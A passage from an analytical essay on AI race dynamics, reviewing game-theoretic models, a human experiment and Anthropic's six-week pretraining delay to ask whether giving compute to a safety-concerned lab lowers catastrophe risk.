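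The regulator in the model can see how the lab uses its compute, but nobody outside Anthropic can currently see how Anthropic uses its own. Gan notes that the company plans its compute as a single pool, and that its 6 percent figure for safety comes from one week of best-effort labels. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so an auditor could find every chip correctly labelled and still misjudge how much the lab was doing to speed up AI. Of the 13 assumptions about how safety research works that Gan tested, this overlap made it hardest to choose a good rule in advance.

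## Do rivals cut safety when a concerned developer gains an advantage?

In the earlier two-lab examples, a lab that lost compute cut its safety work because its rival was doing more, or because it had less compute to spend. Competition can also lead it to cut safety work, which uses compute and time that could help it win customers or reach a powerful system first. A developer that has just fallen behind may decide it can't spare them. Premise 4 of the case for the shift, that rivals do not race harder because they have fallen behind, would then be false, and the rivals' extra recklessness could cancel out whatever safety the concerned developer adds.

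### An early model of the race

Much of the later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which appeared first as a technical report and then in a journal in 2016.

In the model, several teams race to build the first true AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins outright. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' systems do no harm, so the model follows the race-winner rule.

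A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, which Armstrong and his co-authors call "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second-place team.

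1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ.
2. Winning that way gives the follower a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s · (1 − e).
3. The follower therefore holds back as long as s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader chooses exactly that level, or total safety if Δ/e is above 1.

Suppose e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. It can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the leader is the concerned lab and 0.1 of capability moves to it from its rival, the lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent. If the concerned lab is behind, the same transfer shrinks the lead to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90 percent. So in this model it is safer to help whichever lab is already ahead. It makes no difference which lab is more concerned about safety, because every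 team in the model has the same preferences.

In step 3, e is the follower's enmity. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 can reach a safety level of 0.6 if the follower's enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if it is 1. Even a very careful leader can't exceed these limits without losing the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more enmity always raises the risk and that more teams usually do. Surprisingly, more information can raise it too. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own, and 67 percent if every team knows every capability. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent.

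Later models dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, a lead only makes winning more likely. Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. Learning about a rival's capability can now lower the risk, because competitors who discover they are far apart compete less, although those who discover they are close compete harder. Public information is more dangerous only in highly decisive races.

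Falling behind doesn't always make a competitor reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models competition between states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. The trailing state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, as long as the two are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. Highly hostile states behave differently. The model is about states, and it isn't obvious how hostile AI companies are in comparison. Companies can lose a great deal of money to a rival, but they can also work for it, buy from it or invest in it.

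### Who should get cheaper compute?

Jensen and colleagues ask which developer someone should choose if they can lower the price of compute for one. This is almost exactly the question that matters for the shift.

Each developer buys as much compute as it likes at a price of r per unit and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). The previous section gave the formulas that turn these amounts into a level of performance, p, and odds of safety, s. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance:

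q = p / (sum of every developer's p)

So if one developer's performance is 3 and its only rival's is 1, it wins with probability 0.75. The prize is worth 1, but only if there is no disaster. If there is one, every developer pays a cost, d, which can differ between developers. With σ as the probability that there is no disaster, a developer's expected payoff is:

σ · q − (1 − σ) · d − r · (Xs + Xp)

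Jensen and colleagues calculate σ in two ways. In their base case, any developer can cause a disaster, whether it wins or loses, and σ is the product of all the developers' chances of not causing one. Two developers that are each 75 percent safe then give the world a 56 percent chance of avoiding disaster. In the other case, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is 75 percent.

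They also define concern in two ways. A concerned developer may believe that safety is *hard*, meaning that a given amount of compute produces less safety than its rival thinks. Or it may agree with its rival about the technology but *fear disaster more*, which gives it a higher d. People who worry about AI often hold both views, but they have different effects in the model.

Every developer in the model also wants to win. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that one that cared only about safety would behave differently.

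### What the subsidies do

The model has no simple algebraic solution, so Jensen and colleagues solved it on a computer. They had each developer respond repeatedly to the others' latest choices until none wanted to change its own.

A large enough subsidy to any one developer, whether or not it is concerned about safety, drives the risk of disaster toward zero, provided that developers lose something in a disaster. With nearly free compute, the favoured developer can win easily while still spending heavily on safety, and its rivals become practically unable to compete. But a smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely unless θ, the safety-performance trade-off, is low, so a donor who runs out of money halfway may do harm. The large-subsidy result also assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake would spend some of its subsidised compute on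 performance even if it had no rivals.

For smaller subsidies, the better recipient depends on what concern means and on who can cause a disaster.

| What concern means | Who can cause a disaster | Better developer to subsidise |
|---|---|---|
| Believing safety is hard | Only the winner | The concerned one, if it is much more concerned; otherwise it depends |
| Believing safety is hard | Any developer | It depends, even if one is much more concerned |
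| Fearing disaster more | Any developer | The less concerned one if θ is low; otherwise it depends |
| Fearing disaster more | Only the winner | Much the same, with some exceptions when θ is near zero |

The case for the shift is strongest when the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Such a rival will do almost nothing to make its system safe, so it is important that it doesn't win. If losers can also cause disasters, keeping the rival from winning is not enough. And if the rival is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising it instead can be safer.

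Jensen and colleagues found it difficult to give a general rule when concern means fearing disaster more. In one of their examples, one developer fears disaster twice as much as the other, and a subsidy that halves the price of compute does more good if it goes to the less fearful developer, at every value of θ. In another, safety work is ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, and the subsidy does more good if it goes to the more fearful developer once θ is high enough.

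"Better" here means better than giving the same subsidy to the other developer, so the better subsidy may still be worse than none. In an example where the developers differ in how good they are at improving performance, the safest policy at high θ is to subsidise neither. When θ is moderately high, subsidising the more productive one is best, because an even race gives both a stronger reason to cut safety. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result that a large lead is safer than a small one.

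### Why the unconcerned rival cuts corners

Subsidizing the less concerned developer could be safer, according to Jensen and colleagues, because the two developers react differently to falling behind. If the concerned developer gets the subsidy, its rival cuts corners to stay competitive, and the concerned developer may not be able to make up for this with its own safety work. The less concerned developer feels less pressure and becomes more careful when it gets the subsidy instead, while the concerned one, now behind, doesn't lower its standards by much.

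The payoff formula shows why. If any developer can cause a disaster, a developer's payoff before paying for compute is σ · (q + d) − d. When it moves a little compute from safety to performance, σ falls and q rises. The move is worthwhile if the percentage rise in q + d is larger than the percentage fall in σ. For a small improvement in performance, the rise in q + d is proportional to:

q · (1 − q) / (q + d)

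This expression measures a developer's incentive to cut safety. The table gives its value for an unconcerned developer (d = 0.1) and a concerned one (d = 1).

| Chance of winning (q) | Temptation, unconcerned developer | Temptation, concerned developer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.01 |

As the unconcerned developer's chance of winning falls from 70 to 30 percent, its temptation to cut safety doubles. It would lose little in a disaster except the prize, which it now probably won't win anyway, so it has less reason to avoid the risk. The concerned developer's temptation hardly changes, because it wants to avoid a disaster whether or not it expects to win.

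The unconcerned developer is most tempted to race when its chance of winning is about 23 percent, and the temptation falls as that chance shrinks further. When it has almost no chance of winning, even a mild fear of disaster outweighs the little it could gain by racing. This helps explain why a huge subsidy to one developer is safe even though a moderate one may not be.

A tax has a similar effect. Jensen's notes on the model, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, conclude that if only one developer can be charged more for compute, it is better to charge the safety-conscious one, because it will cut safety by less relative to performance. An advocate of the shift might find this perverse, since it penalises a developer for being reliable. Over a longer period than the model covers, such a tax would also give developers a reason not to become concerned about safety, or not to admit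 that they are.

### Moving compute instead of adding it

Jensen and colleagues checked each claim at a finite number of parameter values, focusing on those they thought likely. They acknowledge that their claims are not strict mathematical results, so exceptions may exist at other values. In the model, developers also can't enter or fully leave the race, they know one another's beliefs, and they make a single choice rather than reacting over years.

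The most important limitation in applying these results to a shift in compute is that a subsidy gives compute to one developer without taking any from the others. This could bias the results in either direction. A subsidy adds compute to the race, and when θ is high, extra compute makes developers less safe even if their relative positions don't change. A pure transfer avoids that problem. But in the model, the rival of a subsidised developer can still buy all the compute it wants at the old price, while a rival that loses chips in a transfer can't. A transfer may therefore set the rival back further and tempt it more to cut safety.

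To see what a transfer might do, suppose labs A and B share 100 units of compute and use all of it. Lab A is the concerned one, so d is again 1 for A and 0.1 for B. In the scaling formulas, α and β are 0.5, θ is 1, h is 10 and g is 1, so a lab's safety depends only on how it divides its compute, not on how much it has. The safety shares in the table are for the rule under which either lab can cause a disaster.

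| A's compute | B's compute | A's safety share | B's safety share | Disaster risk, either lab | Disaster risk, winner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 56% | 47% | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| 30 | 70 | 52% | 37% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 52% | 33% | 20.3% | 12.0% |
| 70 | 30 | 54% | 30% | 20.8% | 11.7% |
| 90 | 10 | 60% | 27% | 20.6% | 10.5% |
| 99 | 1 | 76% | 27% | 18.5% | 7.3% |

If both labs kept their safety shares fixed, the risk under the either-lab rule would be the same in every row, so all of the change comes from how they react to each other. When A grows from 30 units to 70, B cuts its safety share from 37 to 30 percent, while A raises its own by only two percentage points. The risk rises from 19.4 to 20.8 percent, even though the two labs' total safety effort rises from about 41 units to 46.

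If only the winner can cause a disaster, the risk barely changes over the same range, because B becomes more reckless but also less likely to win. Under either rule, the shift clearly reduces risk only when B has very little left. If B stopped building dangerous systems at that point, the risk would fall much further.

These effects are small and come from one set of made-up numbers. They suggest that racing could cancel a modest benefit from the shift, but not that it would outweigh a large one. If B thought safety was trivially easy, as some of Jensen's developers do, keeping B from winning would matter more.

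*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, some of it moves from safety to speed. A shift that turns a small concerned lab into another serious contender might therefore intensify the race, while one that concentrates compute in fewer firms might make it less intense.

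In the same model, giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner. Whether it makes AI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. If there are few enough, extra resources make AI safer. In its account of the research, UChicago Harris (2026) explains that this is because firms can then work on both safety and capability. If this also holds for one firm at a time, taking compute from a rival in a small industry would make that rival's systems less safe.

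Polborn (2025) analysed a race in which all players choose the same level of dangerous activity, even if they value the prize differently. The most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. If AI development works like that, strengthening a careful company would do little good as long as its most reckless competitor stayed in the race.

The 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors offers some support for the shift. In it, a cautious, publicly funded developer can improve outcomes in some circumstances, partly because private firms respond by becoming more cautious. Unlike Jensen's subsidised developers, this one is designed to put safety ahead of speed. So a rival's reaction may depend more on whether a concerned developer uses its extra compute to race than on how much it gains.

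### Do people cut corners when they fall behind?

In many of these models, the trailing competitor takes more risks or moves faster. Even in the cooperative arrangement studied in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm that is strictly behind always develops at full speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behave in such a race.

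Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

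Winners who had made unsafe choices also risked a setback, in which they would lose all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum that differed between treatments. Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned to compare maximums of 60 and 90 percent, and later added a treatment with a maximum of 10 percent.

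Neither main prediction held up. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both original treatments, and their willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. In the 10 percent treatment, the rate of unsafe choices was 64 percent, a small to moderate difference.

The findings about racing come from exploratory analyses carried out afterwards. The clearest is that players copied their opponents. If a player's opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. At 2.3 times the odds, a player who otherwise had an even chance of choosing unsafe development would choose it about 70 percent of the time.

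The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each additional step ahead cut a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about 26 percent, which was barely significant (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first choice, the estimate was 21 percent and no longer significant. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, being further ahead went with slightly more unsafe choices. Position had no significant effect in simpler models that averaged over these situations.

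Position is also hard to separate from behaviour in this game, because players get ahead by choosing unsafe development. A better test of the shift would give a randomly chosen player a head start, or transfer progress from one player to the other. Any difference in later choices would then be due to the change in position.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the results to firms. The setback affected only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt the loser, so the experiment didn't test how people treat a shared danger. The players were individuals competing for £2 in one part of an experiment that lasted about 20 minutes. Companies compete for much larger rewards, but they also have boards, regulators and reputations, and some of their staff would object to cutting safety.

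The experiment raises a doubt about one part of Jensen and colleagues' explanation, that a concerned developer largely keeps its standards when its rival cuts corners. Participants in the experiment often lowered theirs, although they weren't selected for their concern about safety. If concerned developers also tend to match their rivals, a shift that made an unconcerned developer more reckless could make the concerned one less careful too.

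In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of unsafe choices ranged from 17 to 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. One smaller model could recite the rules almost perfectly but often failed to keep track of the race. These results are therefore weak evidence of how companies would react.

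## Can a cautious leader slow the race?

If a developer's closest rival needs three months to match its best system, the developer can pause for three months to study that system without falling behind. Alexander's 2022 defence of careful AI companies relied partly on this argument, and many people who want concerned developers to have more compute hope the extra compute will put one of them far enough ahead to pause. Some also hope that rivals will slow down when they see the leader doing so. If rivals don't slow down, the leader's pause holds back the most dangerous systems only until a rival builds them, even if no rival cuts corners on safety.

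### How long is the lead?

*Lead time* is how long the next developer would take to reach the leader's present capability. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a November 2026 passage in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This roughly fits the lag that Epoch AI and the Singapore Consensus estimated for open-weight models.

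The shorter of these leads matters more to a company deciding whether to pause. A developer that is a year ahead of China but two months ahead of another American company can pause for only two months before it loses first place. Outsiders mostly compare released models, so they may misjudge a lead that depends on systems a company uses only internally.

Whether a few months' lead is enough depends on how hard the remaining safety problems are. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026, for the AI Futures Project) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. On that view, no company could get far enough ahead to solve the problem alone. A three-month lead would be much more useful if researchers mostly need time to test and secure each new system.

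### A race between three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) adds rivals to the single-lab model in Gan's other paper and keeps the same start, finish and compute growth. Each lab has its own compute and chooses a fixed share of it to use for capability research. Another 5 percent always goes to safety, and the rest goes to serving customers.

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of every lab. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize and every lab keeps a business of fixed value. Finishing early raises a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year before two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together.

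Suppose there are N labs, and total hazard would fall by V if every lab took one more month. A lab decides whether to take an extra month alone as follows.

1. Each lab is the source of 1/N of the hazard, so its own delay lowers the total by only V/N.
2. The delay costs it r, because it receives its profits later, and κ(N − 1)π/N, because it becomes less likely to win the prize. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
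3. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if V is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a *common rule* that binds every lab, slowing down further is worthwhile until V falls to 0.25 percent. The threshold is lower because every lab takes the same extra month, so the whole of V counts and no lab's chance of winning changes. The table shows how this difference affects the race.

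| Scenario | Compute used for capability research | Length of the race | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rule behind the 6 percent figure nearly halts capability research. Labs put less than a thousandth of their compute into it, and they finish only because their compute keeps doubling. If the rule can delay the race by no more than a year, the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent, not much lower than when two labs race without any rule.

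### If only one lab slows down

Gan also holds one of the three labs to a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one lab restrained | Catastrophe probability, all three restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one lab slows to the pace the common rule sets, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to every lab.

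Most of this drop comes from the restrained lab's own systems. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, Gan's formulas imply that the probability would still have fallen to about 61 percent, because one of the three sources of danger would have almost disappeared. The rivals' response lowers it by only about four more points. Their research shares fall by almost a third, but they finish in about 20 months, only two months later than they otherwise would. The restrained lab finishes four years after them and has about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize.

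No company is likely to go that far, and the usual proposal is for a leader to slow down only as much as its lead allows. Suppose one lab is four months ahead and halves its research share. In the model, this lengthens its own race from 18 to 22 months, which uses up its lead. If its rivals don't react, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 72 percent. If all three labs halved their research shares, it would fall to 66 percent.

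Creating such a lead would take a large shift of compute. If a third of one lab's compute moves to an equal rival, and both keep dividing their compute as before, the recipient finishes about four months before the lab that lost compute, but only about a month and a half before another lab whose compute did not change. Research has diminishing returns in the model, so even a large advantage in compute produces a fairly small advantage in time.

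These calculations probably undervalue a careful leader in two ways. In the model, a lab that slows down gives the compute it saves to its customers, whereas a real lab could use it for safety research. Each lab's safety findings also protect only that lab in the model, although a real leader could publish its methods.

The lead also becomes more valuable toward the end. At full speed, a lab needs about 15 months to get halfway up the model's capability scale and only three more to reach the top. A leader three months ahead could finish while its rivals were still halfway. Three quarters of the danger lies in that second half, so three months of caution might be more useful there than earlier, though the lab would have less time left to benefit from what it learned.

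### Where the numbers come from

Gan's probabilities are again consequences of a scenario, not estimates of the actual risk. The 18-month race and the 75 percent figure both come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan adapts the third important input, that a year's pause with continued safety research would cut the probability to 40 percent, from a figure in the same example. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half of their compute for capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the model can't be evidence that competition makes labs race at that speed.

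Changing the inputs changes the size of the effect more than its direction. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so restraint could lower the risk by at most 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the race is shorter than about 13 months, labs don't settle on a 50 percent research share at any strength of contest. At the original strength, they choose the maximum share of 95 percent.

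How rivals respond depends more on the assumptions. In the model, slightly restraining one lab makes the others slow down only if the prize is large compared with the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times that business, and with four labs, more than eight times. If it is worth less, the other labs speed up. Gan's baseline sets the ratio at exactly three, the threshold for three labs, so a small amount of restraint has no effect on rivals at first.

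A competitor's restraint affects a lab in two opposite ways. It makes the lab more likely to win, so the lab has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. It also brings the lab's chance of winning closer to even, where an extra month of speed makes the most difference, so the lab has more reason to hurry. The first effect outweighs the second when the prize is very large, and it always does when there are only two labs. A careful leader can therefore expect a better response from a single rival than from many.

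### Models in which rivals follow

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about restraint. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. This can leave every firm better off.

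The word "convincingly" matters because each firm would like its rivals to slow down while it secretly keeps going. In the model, firms also race once their number passes a critical level, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that quit would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it might as well stay in and hope to win. A cautious company in a crowded industry could therefore sincerely say it wishes nobody were building AGI, and still build it.

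Fudenberg and Koh's two models, in which firms can watch each other and react, give more complicated results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate and determines what level of capability is safe. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below that level, and the danger grows the further the firm goes above it.

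One equilibrium of this game seems to confirm the worst fears about a cautious leader. The leader advances to some distance above the safe level and then pauses, while the follower races at full speed the whole time.

Suppose a racing firm advances one unit a month and the safe level rises by half a unit a month. The leader is two units above the safe level and three units ahead of its rival when it pauses. After three months the rival has caught up, and the safe level is still half a unit below both firms. Both then pause for a month until the safe level reaches them, after which they advance together at half a unit a month.

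In this model, the follower does not slow down while it is behind, so the leader loses its whole lead. The pause still works if the follower stops once it is level. Only the most capable system is dangerous, so the follower adds no risk by catching up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms race or pace themselves depends on how dangerous the technology is. They race forever if the hazard is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium if it is high. In between, both racing and pacing are possible, so two identical industries could end up with very different levels of risk. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, though even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race. The modeled firms care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they also cared about the harm a disaster does to other people.

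In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm advances at the same speed until it stops for good. A firm continues as long as the percentage increase in profits from a little more capability exceeds the added risk of disaster. For example, if another month of development would raise its profits by 3 percent, the firm continues only if that month's risk of disaster is below 3 percent.

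If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because it has nobody left to race against. But if a careful firm stops much earlier, its rival continues alone, at least to the point where a monopolist would have stopped. The early stop may still reduce the final level of capability, because a firm whose competitor is far behind gains less from advancing. In several of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, though, a monopolist stops close to where competing firms do, so the reduction would be small.

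### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whether the race ends when one firm wins. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, speed affects who reaches AGI first. When one firm slows down, a rival may be able to slow down too and put more into safety while keeping a good chance of winning. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, there is no single prize. Each firm's profit rises continuously with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a follower that isn't adding to the danger always gains by catching up.

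The models also differ in whose systems are dangerous. Gan assumes that every lab can cause a catastrophe, so if two labs keep racing, most of the danger remains however careful the third is. Fudenberg and Koh count only the risk from the most capable system. Their assumption suits the risk of losing control of an AI more powerful than any before it, while Gan's suits misuse, because a criminal can get help from any model that is good enough, even one six months behind the best.

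Firms in the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make one decision and keep to it. This makes their commitments credible, but it also means that a firm can't pause until a rival catches up and then negotiate. Real companies can do this, but they can also abandon a commitment when it becomes expensive.

AI development probably has some features of each model. Companies sell access to their AI systems continuously, which resembles Fudenberg and Koh's flow of profits. But many of the people running these companies also believe that whoever first automates AI research will gain a lasting advantage, which is closer to a race with a finish line. If that belief grows stronger, rivals might either slow down or speed up when the leading company pauses, and the models don't establish which.

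### Can rivals see that the leader has slowed?

Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful results depend on firms being able to observe one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In *Racing to Ruin*, slow detection makes possible an endless race in which disaster is eventually certain. If each firm also doubts strongly enough that its rival would ever stop, the endless race is the only equilibrium.

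Better monitoring doesn't always help slow the race. When firms moderately trust each other, faster detection can give each a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes attractive again only if detection gets even faster.

Developers have started to look for a shared measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that labs adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve and warning that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a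 model learns skills such as writing code.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits but give reasons to think companies could get around them. (*Perplexity* is another way to express loss.) For instance, a capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity, and an auditor might miss a subtler trick. They also worry about an *overhang*, a stock of better training methods that a company discovers while it isn't allowed to use them. When the limit ends, or someone breaks it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it.

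Many people inside the companies doubt that a leader's example is enough to slow the race. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier developers, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing development across the whole frontier.

### One more lab or a bigger one?

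Unlike giving more compute to an existing careful lab, founding a new one adds a competitor, though people often use the same argument for both. In Gan's model, the danger that a lab must see in a month's progress before it will slow down rises from 5 percent with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

Adding a third lab to a race between two raises the probability of catastrophe, even if the new lab's founder is careful. With two racing labs, the probability is 53 percent. A third lab that behaves like the others raises it to 75 percent, and one that holds back almost completely raises it to 57 percent.

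That comparison depends on how Gan scales the danger. In the baseline, total danger at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, Gan's formulas give about 56 percent for two racing labs, almost the same as for three labs with one holding back. In either case, the restrained newcomer achieves little by holding back. Its founders would have to justify it by its other contributions to safety, such as publishing methods that its rivals adopt.

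Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fragmentation favours speed, which is consistent with Gan's result, although new labs in Gan's model bring their own compute and labs in theirs share a fixed pool. A cautious public developer can help in their model, but it differs from a cautious private lab. A publicly funded project does not have to win the race, so its caution is easier to believe. A private lab that needs revenue to pay for its compute has to compete for customers, and its investors may expect it to win.

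Enlarging an existing lab adds no competitor. If the compute comes from a rival that stays in the race, the number of labs stays the same and the benefit is mainly a longer lead. If the rival leaves, three labs become two, and in Gan's scenario the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53 percent. That 22-point drop is much larger than the three-point drop from using up a four-month lead, and it doesn't require the remaining labs to be unusually careful. But the 53 percent figure applies to two labs of equal size, and the model doesn't cover the case where one is much larger than the other.

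Whether Anthropic should have been founded is a separate question from whether it should get more compute now. Its founding added a competitor, whatever else it did, and withholding compute now can't undo that. Someone could reasonably regret that Anthropic exists and still prefer it to have the next 100,000 chips. The reverse is also possible, since a company that was useful as a small source of safety research might do harm once it is large enough to set the pace.

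In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that by racing to the frontier, Anthropic leads others to race there too. He also points out that a company can set an example on safety from second place. If so, the Race to the Top argument is a stronger reason to keep a careful developer close behind the leader than to put it in the lead. A lead would still give the developer time that it wouldn't have in second place.

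### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic provided a small example of a leader slowing down in late 2026. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety-related work.

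Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" given how short the leads are. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

The two claims are about different things. Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research, so its staff can keep improving existing models and looking for better training methods. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever they have found. This is the same overhang that Larsen and colleagues expect from limits on pretraining, and it means Anthropic can make up most of the lost time.

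If the estimate is right, the delay also took only about three days off the company's research lead, even if it lost six weeks of sales from a new model. A leader can therefore repeat such delays more easily, but each one postpones dangerous capabilities only slightly. In Gan's scenario, a real six-week slowdown at one of three labs would lower the probability of catastrophe by about one percentage point, and a three-day slowdown would lower it by less than a tenth of a point.

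Lifland thinks the estimate slightly understates the delay. The estimate also covers only when capabilities arrive, while Anthropic's stated purpose was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. Six weeks may be long enough to fix particular security weaknesses. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that the delay came with other sacrifices, including the transfer of researchers. An estimate of the pretraining delay alone probably misses the effect of having 100 fewer people working on capabilities.

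Another of Anthropic's steps may slow capabilities more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the automation of AI research would delay full automation by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delays add up because the company would wait again for each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same model as Lifland and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

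Amodei has proposed a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain 126 days, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing could provide. The wait slows research less than one might expect because a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

A commenter called Archimedes also questioned the six-week delay, asking whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public deception. That may be right, but a rival deciding whether to slow down in return would also have to rely on an insider speaking up.

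## Do developers that profess concern provide more safety?

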